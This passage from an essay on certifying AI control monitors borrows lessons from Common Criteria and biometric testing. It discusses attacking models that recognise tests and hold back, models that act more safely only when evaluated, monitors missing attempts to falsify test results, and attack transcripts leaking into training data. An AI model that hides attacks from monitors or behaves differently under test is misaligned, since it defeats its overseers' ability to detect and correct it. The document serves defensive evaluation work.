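Recognition can still affect the miss rate in less obvious ways. An attacking model that recognises a test may hold back, or it may write in its reasoning that this is only a test, which could reveal the attack to a monitor that reads the reasoning. The monitor is often a language model too, and its normal job is close to what the models did for Li and colleagues, which was to read a transcript and classify it. A monitor that recognised staged tasks might judge them more strictly than real ones.

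Testers can check whether a monitor behaves differently under test by putting normal tasks into the test environment. If the monitor flags 3% of them there and 1% of similar tasks in real use, it is probably more suspicious in the test, and its miss rate there is probably too low. Testers can also measure how well the monitor's model tells staged transcripts from real ones and publish the result next to the miss rate, much as Li and colleagues recommend for safety tests in general.

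This objection seriously weakens any estimate of how often a model would attack, but it has much less effect on a miss rate measured with a determined red team. That is a good reason to base the safety argument on the miss rate.

### Results that go out of date

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former Common Criteria evaluator, reports that when the vendor issues a security patch, customers can either install it and leave the certified version behind or keep the certified version and its known flaw. Common Criteria has a procedure for extending a certificate to minor updates, but Patel finds that it is slower than the pace of patches. The study is qualitative and draws partly on one person's work at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so it doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

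Biometric certificates have the same weakness, but a fingerprint sensor can go unchanged for years. An AI agent may run on a new model every few months, and its monitor may get new instructions every week.

Suppose a full test takes four weeks and the operator replaces the agent's model every six. If the operator deploys each new model and starts testing it on the same day, it has a current test result for only two weeks in every six. If it keeps the old model until testing is complete, it always has a current result, but the model in use is always at least four weeks old. If the monitor also changes every three weeks, no full test can finish before the monitor changes again.

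Findings from independent tests of AI models can already be out of date when they are published. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The observations were from 23 September, and METR had already published a later assessment based on much more internal information. The test concerned the model's ability to do AI research, not monitoring, but a red team's report could easily become outdated in the same way.

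A new model may also be harder to monitor without being a better attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that an observer is less able to detect bad behaviour from what the model does and writes. Miss rates measured on Sol might therefore be too low for Astra, even with the same monitor and attacks.

Patel discusses two ways to certify software that changes constantly. The certificate could cover the process that produces each version, with spot checks, or it could cover only a small, stable core. Neither is ready for use, and each would give up part of what a certificate now means. Certifying a stable core looks more promising for AI control. The agent's permissions, how its logs are stored and the rule for ending its access can stay the same through many changes of model, so tests of them could remain valid for longer. The monitor's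 miss rates would need retesting much more often.

Settings can also drift. Patel gives the example of a setting that an administrator changes for troubleshooting and never switches back. The equivalent for an AI monitor might be an alarm threshold that someone raises during a busy week and forgets to lower. Patel's preferred remedy is a command that reports whether a device is still in its certified configuration. An AI operator could run an automatic check that compares the agent's model, permissions, monitor and threshold with the tested versions and alerts someone if any differ.

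Evidence about a system's risk can change even when the system does not. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A retesting rule based only on version numbers would not trigger a retest in response to such evidence, so the test plan also lists events such as a published attack or a real miss.

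Biometrics helps more with another of Patel's open problems, how to write a requirement for a machine-learning component. A Common Criteria requirement is often a list that testers can work through, such as the encryption methods a product supports, but a learned classifier has no such list. Biometric schemes show one way to write a testable requirement anyway, by setting limits on error rates. The objection about expiry is correct, but it mainly supports making tests cheaper and more frequent.

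### Publishing results the attacker can read

Security certification and biometric testing both publish some of their results and restrict the rest. Patel explains that in Common Criteria, the security target and a certification report are public, while the laboratory's detailed technical report goes only to the certification scheme.

AI control needs stricter limits than biometrics on sharing attack details. Someone who reads a recipe for a silicone mask still has to make the mask, but the transcript of a successful attack on a monitor may contain everything needed to repeat it. The transcript may also end up in the training data of a later model, which could then use the method without having to discover it.

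Publishing even a description of the test could distort later results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research suggesting that models that learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely, even if they never mention being tested. If they do so only in tests, their results will look better than they should. Developers can put a unique string of characters in sensitive documents so that others can filter them out of training data, but this works only if everyone who copies the text keeps the string and everyone who trains a model looks for it.

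Error rates are safer to publish than methods, though not harmless. In the billing example, an attacker could learn from a public table that the monitor misses 45% of attempts to falsify test results. The company could publish the worst rate for each effort grade without naming the harm involved, then name it once the weakness is fixed. The public would still learn that a serious weakness exists.

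Secrecy also has drawbacks. Patel recalls a certified device for entering card PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. The people who relied on the device could not see its certification report. Secrecy may protect a weak monitor less than its operator hopes. The search program used by Nasr and colleagues usually got past the defence MELON even without any information about it.

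A reasonable compromise is to publish the rates, sample sizes, versions, dates and the red team's budget, and to let independent reviewers see the rest. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring shows that outside tests of such systems happen and can find gaps. Readers also need to know who controlled the final text. METR disclosed that it drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic could review and edit it, and that METR then approved the result. A smartcard developer has less influence, because it can dispute a score but the certification body decides.

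Restricting the report to insiders may not keep it from the agent, because an agent that maintains a company's software may be able to search the company's shared folders, email and bug reports. The company should store the methods and transcripts where no agent can read them. It should also keep them out of the next model's training data, unless it has chosen to train a monitor or an attacker on them.
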